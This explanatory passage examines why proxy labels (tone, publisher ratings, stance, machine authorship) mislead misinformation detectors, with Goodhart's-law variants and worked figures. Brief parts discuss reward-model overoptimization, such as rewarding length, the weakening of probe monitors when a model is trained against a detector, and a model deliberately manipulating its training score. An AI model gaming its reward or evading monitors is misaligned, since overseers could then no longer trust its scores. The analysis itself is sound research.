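Proxy drift occurs when the gap between what a detector responds to and its target widens over time or with use. The precision of 16 per cent reflects a gap that was there at the start, which one comparison with fact-checkers' verdicts before launch would have revealed. The fall to 10 per cent is drift, so no comparison before launch could have revealed it.

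*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of language models trained for legal reasoning, tracks drift by correlating the proxy score with the true score over a moving window of recent outputs. A correlation that stays at 0.4 suggests the gap was there from the start, while one that falls from 0.4 towards zero suggests drift. This requires true scores for at least some outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases to get them, because the cases a detector misses are among the unflagged ones.

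The table below shows the results of applying the same tone detector to 1,000 posts under different conditions. "Target posts" are the posts the detector should catch. The last column gives the correlation between being flagged and being a target post.

| Condition | Target posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 16% | 70% | 0.18 |
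| True news turns grim | 70 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 11% | 70% | 0.06 |
| Falsehood becomes rarer | 14 of 20 | 392 of 980 | 3% | 70% | 0.09 |
| False posts turn calm | 40 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 10% | 40% | 0.00 |
| The definition widens | 110 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 26% | 55% | 0.12 |

In the second and third rows, the mix of texts changes. After an earthquake, for example, many posts are grim and true. Researchers call the change covariate shift if a given text is as likely to be false as before, and prior probability shift if only the proportions of true and false posts change, as in the third row. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines both terms, along with concept shift, in which the relationship between the texts and their labels changes.

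Writers can also adapt. If a platform deletes angry posts, people who spread false stories have a reason to write calmly. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes fraudsters doing something similar when they change their methods but keep the statistical profile of legitimate payments.

In the last row, the texts stay the same but the target changes. The platform decides that misinformation also includes true but misleading posts, which adds 100 posts to the target, 40 of them negative. The detector now misses 90 target posts instead of 30, and its correlation with the target falls. Its precision still rises from 16 to 26 per cent, so a team that watches only precision would conclude that the detector had improved.

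Solozobov tested how much of this an operator can notice before the true labels arrive. He injected several kinds of drift into a dataset of about 590,000 payments and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in learning which payments were fraudulent. Monitoring without labels detected the drift in every window when the inputs changed, but in none when only the link between inputs and fraud changed. No method that uses only inputs could have done better in the second case. An operator can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, but only while that confidence matches the true probabilities. Solozobov notes that these estimates are typically too high after the link has changed.

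### Goodhart's law and the use of the score

The remaining cause of drift is using the score. A developer may have a language model write many answers and keep the one that scores best, or train the model to score well. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

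*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest of them and the hardest to avoid. Choosing the answer with the highest score selects partly for the target and partly for error in the score. Suppose truthfulness varies among a model's answers with a variance of 1, and the detector's score is truthfulness plus an unrelated error with a variance of 3. The score then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and it correlates with truthfulness at 0.5. If truthfulness and error both follow bell curves, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 points, above average. Truthfulness accounts for a quarter of the score's variance, so it accounts for a quarter of that lead, or 1.25 points, and error accounts for the other 3.75. Picking the most truthful answer directly would have gained 2.5 points of truthfulness.

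In general, with a correlation of ρ, a share ρ² of the gain in score is real. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the same rule but calls the rest "pure gaming", which is too strong, since nobody in this example games anything. Selection still helps. Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the expected lead in score from 5 to 7.7 points and the gain in truthfulness from 1.25 to 1.9. But a developer who takes the score at face value will overestimate how truthful the chosen answer is.

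Whether stricter selection keeps improving the goal depends on the shape of the errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that when errors are bell-shaped and smaller than the variation in the goal, raising the threshold keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between score and goal among the selected items falls towards zero. They call this case benign. Heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve, can reverse the result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the top scores can correlate negatively with the goal. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, and with one choice of parameters each doubling of a high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a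 quarter. A detector might have errors like this if a few odd phrases send its score very high, and a search through enough answers will find those phrases.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection leads to a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it with extrapolating beyond the data. Among ordinary posts, the calmer ones may be more often true, but the calmest texts a model can write may include invented laboratory reports. The earthquake similarly exposes the detector to texts unlike those its builders studied, but this is not a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense because nobody was optimizing anything.

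In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. Careful reporters may tend to be both calm and accurate, but training a model to sound calm doesn't make it check its facts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained on a learned quality score, gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the score may come to reward length, and the model then writes longer answers that are no better.

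Training a model against one detector can also make others less accurate. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a language model to lower its score on a text toxicity classifier, then tried to detect toxicity with probes. These are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes that had played no part in the training reached an AUROC of 0.87, and probes newly trained on the altered model reached only 0.77. Training against a probe's score preserved the other probes' accuracy better, but the resulting model produced 27 to 36 per cent more toxic outputs than the one trained against the classifier.

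*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims, such as the writers who calm their false posts to avoid deletion. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A platform that promoted posts with low falsehood scores would create a similar incentive, because even honest writers would gain more from softening their tone than from checking their facts. A model in training could in principle manipulate its score deliberately too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that its models were too weak for this to be expected in its experiments, and that its results might not hold for stronger models.

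None of the four variants covers a redefined target, where the people who set the policy change what counts as harm but the proxy and the texts stay the same.

### When errors average out

Proxies can still be useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against maximizing a proxy merely because it correlates with the target, but adds that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target. A weak proxy can also save work. Fact-checkers with time for 100 posts would find about 10 false ones in a random sample, but about 16 among posts flagged by the original tone detector. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it is a poor way to estimate how much falsehood there is because the fact-checkers would never see the calm falsehoods.

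Errors in training labels do little harm if they are random. Suppose raters mislabel 20 per cent of posts, whatever the posts contain. If 90 per cent of one kind of post are false, raters will label 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent, of them "false". If 10 per cent of another kind are false, raters will label 26 per cent of them "false". The majority label for each kind is the same as it would be without errors, so with enough labels a detector can reach the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels.

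A detector trained on noisy labels does need more of them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compare the noisy share's distance from one half with the true share's distance. Here those distances are 0.24 and 0.40, a ratio of 0.6, so under their bounds a detector needs about 2.8 times as many labels. Random errors are also tolerable when choosing between detectors. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a perfect classifier still gets the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels if the errors don't depend on the text and correct labels remain common enough.

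Spam filtering works well in practice despite imperfect labels. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that users' spam labels contain more errors than the decisions of the best filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source. They consider such labels appropriate for training filters but problematic for testing them. If 5 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect filter appears to be wrong 5 per cent of the time.

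Systematic labelling errors don't average out as the training data grows. Suppose the training label is negative tone, so every calm falsehood is labelled "true". More examples of calm falsehoods only train the detector to classify them as true with higher confidence. For cases like this, Zhu and colleagues prove that if the best decisions according to the labels and according to the truth may differ on 10 per cent of texts, no method that learns from those labels alone can guarantee an error rate within 5 percentage points of the best possible, however many labels it gets.

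In the original set of 1,000 posts, the tone label matches the truth on 610 (70 negative false posts and 540 calm true ones). If a detector matches the tone label 95 per cent of the time, the agreement bound implies that it matches the truth on between 56 and 66 per cent of posts. With more data, its match with tone approaches 100 per cent and its match with the truth approaches 61 per cent. A test set with tone labels would measure only the match with tone.

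Adding raters has the same limit. If seven volunteers judge each post, the majority will outvote one who clicks carelessly. But if none of them looks up the claim and all of them trust a calm tone, all seven will label a calmly worded falsehood "true".

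## Source reputation and stance as training labels

Builders of misinformation detectors often train on labels assigned without fact-checking the texts. Some give every article its publisher's reliability rating. Others label texts by stance, such as whether a post opposes vaccination.

### From a publisher's rating to an article's label

Several organisations rate news publishers. NewsGuard employs trained journalists to do this, while lay volunteers run Media Bias/Fact Check. NELA-GT-2019, a widely used dataset, holds about 1.18 million news articles from 261 publishers, so labelling every article with its publisher's rating takes at most 261 ratings.

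Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) write in *Yesterday's News* that this practice assumes an article from a reliable publisher is more likely to be factual than one from an unreliable publisher. They add that unreliable publishers may mix in sound articles to seem more trustworthy. The assumption is about averages, but every article gets its publisher's label. In September 2018, for instance, the *Daily Mail* reported that Roy Moore, a failed candidate for the US Senate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* that the story was reliable and very similar to coverage on highly rated sites such as the BBC's, but the *Daily Mail*'s low rating made it a training example of unreliable news.

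### How well the ratings match the articles

Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2023) made the most careful comparison, in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*. They started with about 102,000 articles whose publishers had a reliability rating from NewsGuard and a political leaning from BuzzFeed. They then drew 1,000 published between 1 and 10 February 2018, with 250 from each combination of high or low rating and left or right leaning.

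A journalism professor and two doctoral students, one of them a former professional fact-checker, practised on other articles for four rounds. The two students then divided the 1,000 articles between them. They set aside 93 that were not about US politics, 104 that were politically neutral and 97 that they could not verify, such as pure opinion pieces. They checked the claims in the other 706 against fact-checking sites, official documents, recordings of speeches and reports in reputable newspapers. They judged 516 articles mostly true, 169 a mix of true and false, and 21 mostly false. In the analysis, "false" covers the 190 mixed and mostly false articles.

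Park and colleagues left 44 articles from CNN and NPR out of the comparison because those publishers counted as centrist. The other 662 divide like this:

| | Article judged false | Article judged true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher rated unreliable | 118 | 250 | 368 |
| Publisher rated reliable | 72 | 222 | 294 |
| Total | 190 | 472 | 662 |

The publisher's label agrees with the coders on 118 + 222 = 340 articles, or 51 per cent. Labels dealt out at random in the same proportions would agree on about 48 per cent, and calling every article true would agree on 71 per cent. If we treat a low rating as a flag for falsehood, its precision is 118 out of 368, or 32 per cent. Among articles from highly rated publishers, 24 per cent were false, so a low rating raises the chance of falsehood only slightly. The correlation between the two labels is

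(118 × 222 − 250 × 72) / √(368 × 294 × 190 × 472) ≈ 0.08

Political leaning gave a very different result. The publisher's leaning matched the article's on 631 of the 662 articles (95 per cent), a correlation of 0.91. The difference makes sense because a partisan publisher can take the same side in nearly everything it prints, while even a careless one prints a great deal that is true. This level of agreement may not hold everywhere. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study of 460 articles on gun policy and immigration, in which ratings by members of the public differed from the publisher's leaning more than half the time.

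Publishers differed in accuracy, but the ratings reflected those differences poorly. The coders judged only 12 of 76 articles false at Bipartisan Report, which had a low rating, compared with 32 of 79 at News Busters, which had a high one. The rating did fit Palmer Report, where they judged 47 of 63 articles false.

### Limits of the comparison

The balanced sample lowers the agreement figure. More than half of the 662 articles came from low-rated publishers. If such publishers supplied only a tenth of the articles and the error rates stayed the same, agreement would be 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.76, or about 72 per cent. The ratings would be no more informative. Agreement would be higher only because more of the articles came from highly rated publishers, whose articles are mostly true.

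The sample also covers only ten days and 18 publishers, many of them partisan, and it excludes neutral articles. Reputation might work better for separating a news agency from a conspiracy site. All 44 articles from CNN and NPR were true, and adding them back to the sample raises agreement to 54 per cent and the correlation to 0.12.

Counting mixed articles as false matters even more, since they make up 169 of the 190. The coders called an article mixed if it had a misleading headline or at least one major claim that was exaggerated, speculative or out of context. If only the 21 mostly false articles counted as false, the precision of a low rating would fall below 6 per cent, even if low-rated publishers had printed all of them.

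The coders agreed with each other less on credibility than on leaning (0.73 and 0.91, corrected for chance), so some of the mismatch is probably coding error. They did not see the publisher's name when they judged leaning, but the paper doesn't say whether they saw it when they judged credibility. If they did, seeing it is more likely to have moved their judgements towards the ratings than away from them.

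### What this does to a detector's accuracy

In an earlier study, several of the same researchers had trained a detector on publisher labels and reported an accuracy of 87.9 per cent. Park and colleagues trained one on the coders' labels instead, with the same features, including sentence structure, emotional tone and words for political identities, and the same algorithm, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Accuracy fell to 74.5 per cent.

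Their paper compares this with a baseline of 58.9 per cent for always choosing the more common label. That baseline looks like a mistake, because 516 of the 706 articles were true. A program that called every article true would be right 73 per cent of the time, less than two points below the trained detector. The 58.9 per cent matches a table in the paper that appears to swap the numbers of true and false right-leaning articles.

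The correct baseline also changes how to interpret the paper's finding of political bias. The detector was right about 81.5 per cent of left-leaning articles and 65.9 per cent of right-leaning ones. But 80 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 64 per cent of the right-leaning ones were true, so a program that labelled every article true would show nearly the same gap.

The earlier study used far more training articles, so the drop from 87.9 to 74.5 per cent doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the labels. The agreement bound is a better way to interpret the higher figure. If a detector matches publisher labels 87.9 per cent of the time, and those labels match the coders' verdicts on 51.4 per cent of the same articles, then the detector matches the verdicts on between 39 and 64 per cent. Even the top of that range is below the 71 per cent it would get by calling every article true.

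### Recognising the publisher

Park and colleagues suggest that publisher labels are easier to predict because a model can learn to identify the publisher. Zhou's team had already tested this by training RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on news articles with publisher labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

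Splitting the articles at random put the same publishers in the training and test sets, and RoBERTa matched 96.9 per cent of the test labels. Keeping all of a publisher's articles on one side of the split reduced accuracy to an average of 80.4 per cent over five runs. Accuracy ranged from below 60 per cent to above 90, depending largely on which publishers were in the test set. The accuracy of a simpler model that used only the words in headlines fell from 77.5 to 67.2 per cent.

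Zhou and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the publishers, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer meant anything, and returned to the random split. RoBERTa still matched 95.0 per cent of the labels, which it could do only by learning which publisher had which label. The 96.9 per cent it had reached with the real labels is therefore not evidence that it could recognise unreliable news.

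The 80.4 per cent score on new publishers can't come from memorised names alone, but it only measures agreement with publisher ratings, and nobody had checked the articles themselves. RoBERTa did best on new publishers whose articles resembled those of a training publisher with the same label. A new site that spreads false stories in an unfamiliar style would probably be harder to detect.

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a larger scale, with 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, after masking text that would identify the publisher. Their detector's verdicts correlated with the publisher labels at 0.46 on a random split and 0.37 on unseen publishers. Performance did not drop on articles about COVID-19, even though the training set contained none.

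Political leaning caused the largest drop in correlation. When the detector was trained on centrist and left-leaning publishers and tested on right-leaning ones, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.19. In the opposite direction, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30. One possible reason is that the detector learned the themes and vocabulary of unreliable publishers on one political side, which help little in recognising those on the other.

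### Where publisher labels help

Publisher labels can still improve a detector if the alternative is worse. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) trained BERT on three smaller datasets with a label for each article, then added about 408,000 articles with publisher labels to each training set. They measured the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

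Adding the publisher labels lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.7 points on test articles from the same dataset but raised it by 27.0 points on test articles from the other datasets. A researcher who tested only within one dataset would have concluded that the labels slightly hurt performance.

The gain is so large partly because the small datasets were poor training data. One of them, ISOT, takes all its true articles from Reuters and its false ones from various other sites. Thibault and colleagues found that its 40 most frequent words, or its publication dates alone, predict its labels unrealistically well. A detector trained on ISOT scored 99.9 on ISOT's test articles but only 22.4 on FakeNewsNet, a dataset with a lot of celebrity news. Ratings of a few hundred publishers improve on a shortcut like "written by Reuters" because no single house style goes with the label "true".

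Kishi and colleagues also added the same articles without their labels, using a method that trains a detector to give consistent answers when its input changes slightly. This lowered the scores on other datasets by about one point on average, so the benefit came from the ratings as well as the extra text.

However, some of the test sets favour publisher labels. All of ISOT's true articles come from Reuters, so a detector can do well there by recognising the source, and every detector trained with publisher labels scored above 92 on it. On the other two datasets, detectors trained with publisher labels but not on those datasets scored only 57 to 70. FakeNewsNet isn't fully independent of source either, because its celebrity section draws one of its two classes from publishers of known reputation, as Verhoeven and colleagues note.

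These results support using publisher labels to make training data more varied. They provide little evidence about whether a detector can distinguish a publisher's false articles from its true ones, which a platform needs it to do if the platform removes individual articles.

### The defence of publisher ratings

Defenders of the ratings can point out that different raters largely agree. Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several sets of publisher ratings and found that they corresponded closely (*High Level of Correspondence across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets*). Verhoeven and colleagues add that ratings by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check correlate well with those of professional fact-checkers.

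Agreement among raters is good evidence that the ratings measure something real about publishers, but it doesn't show that they can be used to label individual articles. If one publisher gets 30 per cent of its stories wrong and another gets 5 per cent wrong, every rater may correctly rank the second above the first. But a builder who labels all of the first publisher's stories "false" mislabels 70 per cent of them. Ratings are a sensible basis for deciding which publishers to check first, or for comparing how much traffic good and bad publishers get.

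Builders can also try to correct the labels. Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, collected 10,377 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines that linked to news sites rated reliable and 4,267 that linked to sites rated unreliable. A source label can be wrong about a tweet if the linked article doesn't fit its publisher's rating, or if the tweet distorts a sound article or debunks a false one.

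They trained a detector on the source labels and looked for tweets where it was unsure or contradicted the label. They also sorted users into communities that retweet one another and checked whether each community mostly shared reliable or unreliable sources. The procedure kept a label if the detector and the community both supported it, and reversed the label if both contradicted it. If the two conflicted or the detector was unsure, it sent the tweet to a human or dropped it from the dataset.

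This raised the detector's F1 from 0.77 to 0.82 on 256 hand-labelled tweets. The procedure found 84 per cent of the wrong source labels among those tweets, but only 40 per cent of the labels it marked as suspect were wrong.

The source labels were much more accurate here from the start, with about 17 per cent wrong on the test tweets, compared with 49 per cent in Park's sample. Part of the gap may be real, because the list of unreliable sites included ones that specialise in conspiracy theories. But the test also favoured the source labels, because the annotators saw each site's rating and were told to consider it when they found no other evidence. Sharma and colleagues treated some claims in the test set as true because they came from the news agency AP or the broadcaster NPR, which both had high ratings.

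### Machine authorship as a sign of falsehood

A related proxy is whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Around 2019, when language models became able to write plausible news, some researchers built detectors of machine-written text and presented them as a defence against fake news. Bhat and Parthasarathy tested two of these detectors, Grover and one for text from the language model GPT-2, in *How Effectively Can Machines Defend Against Machine-Generated Fake News?* (2020).

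Each test used 2,000 human-written news articles that both detectors had correctly passed as genuine, edited to make them false. One edit changed a headline about the Mueller report from 10 instances of possible obstruction of justice to 67,497. When the edits changed only numbers, neither detector flagged more than 0.3 per cent of the articles. When the edits swapped people or organisations, so that the accused appeared to be investigating the investigator, Grover flagged at most 18 per cent and the GPT-2 detector flagged none.

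The GPT-2 detector did better when the edits replaced names with unrelated ones. It flagged 68 per cent of the most heavily edited articles, possibly because the new names had not appeared in the genuine articles it was trained on.

Bhat and Parthasarathy also edited machine-written articles without changing their meaning, for instance by breaking up long sentences and removing some uses of "the". Before the edits, Grover and the GPT-2 detector both identified all of these articles as machine-written. After the heaviest edits, Grover identified 6 per cent and the GPT-2 detector 1 per cent.

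Newer detectors may be more reliable at identifying whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They would still be a poor measure of falsehood, because a person can write a lie and a language model can accurately summarise a true report.

### Stance on a topic

The word "stance" covers several relationships, each with a different connection to truth. A post can take a side on a topic, such as vaccination, or on a specific claim, such as "COVID-19 vaccines alter your DNA". A document can also support or contradict someone else's claim, and its stance can then serve as evidence.

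Stance on a topic has the weakest connection, but in some datasets it looks strong. Zhou, Chakraborti and colleagues (2022), in *Insta-VAX*, a different team from the one that shuffled publisher labels, collected Instagram posts about vaccines. They criticise earlier work for treating opposition to vaccines as if it were medical misinformation, so they labelled the two separately. Four paid volunteers judged each of 4,997 posts, and two trained coders checked the results:

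| | Misinformation | No misinformation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against vaccines | 1,101 | 272 | 1,373 |
| Not against vaccines | 14 | 3,610 | 3,624 |
| Total | 1,115 | 3,882 | 4,997 |

The 272 posts in the top row include an advertisement for anti-vaccination bracelets, which takes a side but makes no factual claim. If a platform used opposition to vaccines as its label for misinformation, its precision on these posts would be 80 per cent and its recall 99 per cent. The correlation between the two labels is 0.86, about ten times the correlation between publisher ratings and truth in Park's sample.

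Part of that correlation comes from how the researchers defined misinformation. They counted any claim that vaccines are unnecessary, ineffective, unsafe or part of a conspiracy, all of which are claims against vaccines. A post that exaggerated how well a vaccine works would not fit this definition, so the 14 posts in the second row are little evidence of how common false claims in favour of vaccines are.

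The overlap also makes it hard to know what a detector trained on these posts has learned. The best misinformation detector in the study, which used both the images and the text, reached a macro-F1 of 87.3. A detector that flagged every post opposing vaccines, and no others, would score about 92 on the full set of labelled posts, so the reported result could come from a detector that mostly follows stance.

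The words associated with misinformation in the Insta-VAX posts include hashtags such as "#saynotovaccines", which express opposition to vaccines, and "allergies", which would also appear in a correct warning from a doctor. The researchers also trained a detector of vaccine opposition on hashtags alone. It reached an F1 of 78, and many of its mistakes were on posts that used anti-vaccine hashtags as satire.

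### Agreement with a known false claim

Stance on a specific claim is a much better label if the claim is already known to be false. A tweet that endorses a false claim spreads a falsehood, whatever its tone and whoever posted it. Weinzierl and Harabagiu (2022), in *Identifying the Adoption or Rejection of Misinformation Targeting COVID-19 Vaccines*, describe CoVaxLies, a dataset that pairs tweets with 47 known pieces of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and records whether each tweet accepts the claim, rejects it or takes no side.

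The dataset has 3,720 tweets that accept their claim, 2,194 that reject it and 1,238 that do neither. A detector that flagged every tweet mentioning a false claim would be wrong about 48 per cent of them, including every tweet that tries to correct the claim. *VaccineLies* (Weinzierl and Harabagiu, 2022) quotes a tweet that calls the claim about DNA "absolutely false" and explains that the vaccine's mRNA never enters the nucleus. That tweet shares most of its vocabulary with the tweets that spread the claim.

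When stance is used this way, the people who compile the list decide whether each claim is true. For COVID-19, the compilers took 17 claims from organisations that debunk misinformation, such as the Mayo Clinic. They found the others by searching millions of tweets for answers to questions about confidence in vaccines. Two researchers, one a public health expert, then looked for evidence that each recurring argument was a known misconception or a conspiracy theory. They also included arguments that rested on flawed reasoning.

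That last criterion lets true statements onto the list. Weinzierl and Harabagiu extended the dataset to the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. They list as misinformation, among other concerns, that the vaccine "doesn't counter all cancer-causing HPV subtypes". This is correct, and it is one reason doctors still recommend cervical screening after vaccination. Another entry, about COVID-19 vaccines, is "No long-term study of side effects". The tweets date from July 2021 or earlier, when people had been receiving those vaccines outside trials for less than a year. Someone can draw a bad conclusion from either statement, but a detector that flags every tweet agreeing with them will flag some accurate tweets.

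A list also can't cover a claim that nobody has checked yet. Builders who use a list should therefore say that their detector finds known false claims, and should update the list as the evidence changes.

### The stance of evidence

A detector can look for documents that support or contradict a new claim. The Fake News Challenge, a public competition in 2017, was an attempt to automate one step of this process. Each team's program received a headline and the body of an article, often from different stories, and had to decide whether the body agreed with the headline, disagreed with it, discussed it without taking a side or was unrelated. The organisers hoped such programs would help fact-checkers gather reports for and against a claim.

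A program earned a quarter of a point for recognising that a pair was unrelated. For a related pair, it earned a quarter of a point for recognising the relation and another three quarters for choosing the correct label from the other three. Nearly three quarters of the test pairs were unrelated, and "discusses" was by far the most common label for the rest.

*A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski et al., 2018) showed that a program could earn about 83 per cent of the available points by separating related from unrelated pairs perfectly and answering "discusses" for every related pair. The winning entry earned 82 per cent, so a program that could not tell agreement from disagreement could have won the competition. The leading entries did very badly on "disagrees", the label a fact-checker would most need to find reports that contradict a rumour.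 The paper recommended scoring by macro-F1 instead, because it gives all four labels equal weight.

Even a perfect program would have reported only what the articles assert. If ten sites copy the same false rumour, ten articles agree with it. Someone still has to decide which documents to believe, and deciding by the publisher's rating brings back the problem of source reputation. Documents close to the facts, such as trial results, court records or a recording of the speech in question, would be more reliable.

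### A false claim for vaccines and a true one against them

Two earlier sentences about measles vaccination show how these labels differ. "A single dose of measles vaccine protects everyone who has it, for life" favours the vaccine but is false, while "The measles vaccine can, rarely, cause a seizure with fever, so we have decided against it" opposes it but is true. The table shows what a detector would do if it followed each label perfectly.

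| Label the detector follows | False claim for the vaccine | True claim against the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to vaccination | Misses it | Flags it |
| Agreement with a listed false claim | Flags it only if the list includes it | Passes it unless the list wrongly includes it |
| Contradiction by sound evidence | Flags it | Passes it |
| Low publisher rating | Depends only on who printed it | Depends only on who printed it |
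| Machine authorship | Depends only on who wrote it | Depends only on who wrote it |

Using opposition to vaccination as a proxy for misinformation mislabels both sentences, although the proxy agreed with the misinformation label on 94 per cent of the Insta-VAX posts. Insta-VAX could hardly have exposed the error, because its definition of misinformation excludes false claims in favour of vaccines. CoVaxLies has the same gap, since it lists only claims against vaccination. A detector trained on CoVaxLies would miss the false promise of lifelong protection until someone added that claim to the list.

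Checking both sentences against evidence gives the correct labels, but it requires finding and reading the right documents. Medical sources report that some people remain unprotected after one dose, as well as the rare seizures.

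## Sentiment as a learned stand-in for falsehood

A detector learns to predict publisher ratings or stance because its builders choose them as labels. It usually learns to rely on tone as a shortcut, even if fact-checkers carefully judged every training text.

### Why tone looked useful

Much of the interest in emotion goes back to *The spread of true and false news online*, in which Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter. Replies to false stories expressed more fear, disgust and surprise, and replies to true ones more anticipation, sadness, joy and trust. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, whose responses to false headlines were more negative than their responses to true ones. Both findings concern reactions to a story, but a detector given only the story can use emotion only if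 it is in the text itself.

Nokhbeh Zaeem, Li and Barber (2020), in *On Sentiment of Online Fake News*, measured the association between positive tone and truth in four datasets, about 85,000 labelled items in all. They used three sentiment-analysis programs to rate tone and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma to measure the association. Among all pairs of items that differ in both tone and truth, gamma is the share in which the more positive item is also the truer one, minus the share in which it is the less true one.

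Apart from two results slightly below zero, the association between positive sentiment and truth ranged from 0.037 to 0.475, depending on the dataset and the program. At 0.475, the more positive item is the truer one in 74 per cent of pairs, and at 0.037 in 52 per cent. The two results below zero were both for Liar, a dataset of short political statements, and the reported average of 0.220 leaves them out. Including them lowers it to 0.18. More than half of the items were also labelled according to their publisher, a method that has weaknesses.

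The counts for two of the datasets show how much the link can vary. One contains political news and the other celebrity news, both judged by fact-checkers. AFINN, the sentiment program used here, adds up scores for positive and negative words.

| Tone | PolitiFact (politics): items | Share true | GossipCop (celebrities): items | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 307 | 31% | 5,014 | 72% |
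| Neutral | 596 | 72% | 10,293 | 74% |
| Positive | 153 | 63% | 6,821 | 82% |
| All | 1,056 | 59% | 22,128 | 76% |

A detector that flagged every negative item would have a precision of 69 per cent on PolitiFact and catch about half of the false items. On GossipCop its precision would be 28 per cent, barely above the 24 per cent expected from random flagging. On PolitiFact, neutral items were true more often than positive ones. Gamma does not capture this pattern because it measures only a steady trend from negative to positive.

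Other researchers have found different patterns. Nokhbeh Zaeem and her colleagues cite a widely used study of Twitter in which news that lacked credibility was more emotional, both positively and negatively, but especially positively. The writer's motive may also matter. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes research on Jayson Blair, a reporter who invented stories mainly for money. His fabrications contained few metaphors, while people who fabricate news for ideological reasons use more. To and Chun (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Linguistic Correlates of COVID-19 Misinformation on X/Twitter*, found that sentiment was one of the markers of misinformation in their data, but they want outside validation before anyone relies on it.

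Many developers used emotion anyway. The review *Emotion Detection for Misinformation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identified 90 articles, published from 2016 onwards, that used sentiment or emotion as a feature for detecting or analysing misinformation. Adding a weakly associated feature is reasonable when a detector also has better evidence, but it becomes a problem when the detector has no better evidence or never learns to use it.

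### Why training prefers the easier cue

During training, a detector assigns a probability p to each text's correct label and is penalised by −ln p. The correction each text makes to the detector's output is proportional to 1 − p. At the start, when the detector does no better than chance, p and the correction are both about 0.5.

Detectors learn tone quickly because most start from a language model that already represents "wonderful" and "disgusting" very differently, and a small adjustment turns that difference into a classification. If tone matches the label in every training text, the detector soon gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and the correction it receives falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Any harder cue, such as whether the claim fits the facts, then gets a tenth of the training signal it would have had, even though the detector has learned nothing about facts.

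If tone fits the label in only 80 per cent of the texts, a detector that relies on tone alone does best by giving the correct label a probability of 0.8 when tone fits and 0.2 when it doesn't. Each angry truth or calm falsehood therefore continues to produce a correction of 0.8 during training. These texts show that tone isn't enough, but the detector may respond by memorising them or by picking up another surface cue, because the wording of a calm false sentence may not reveal that it's false.

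### Reversing the link between tone and truth

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested how readily detectors take this route. They used 14 existing misinformation datasets and two of their own, with at most 1,000 texts from each. A sentiment classifier sorted the texts by tone, and the researchers dropped the neutral ones. They then paired tone and truth one way for training and the other way for testing:

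| | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Negative | Positive |
| Test | Positive | Negative |

A detector that judges truth should do no worse on such a test, but one that has learned "positive means false" will get everything wrong. For comparison, the team trained a second copy of each detector on the same number of randomly chosen texts and gave it the same test.

DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT, correctly classified 89.7 per cent of the test texts from Pheme, a dataset of Twitter rumours, after random training, and 31.0 per cent after training with the reversed link. BERT's accuracy fell further, from 86.2 to 6.9 per cent.

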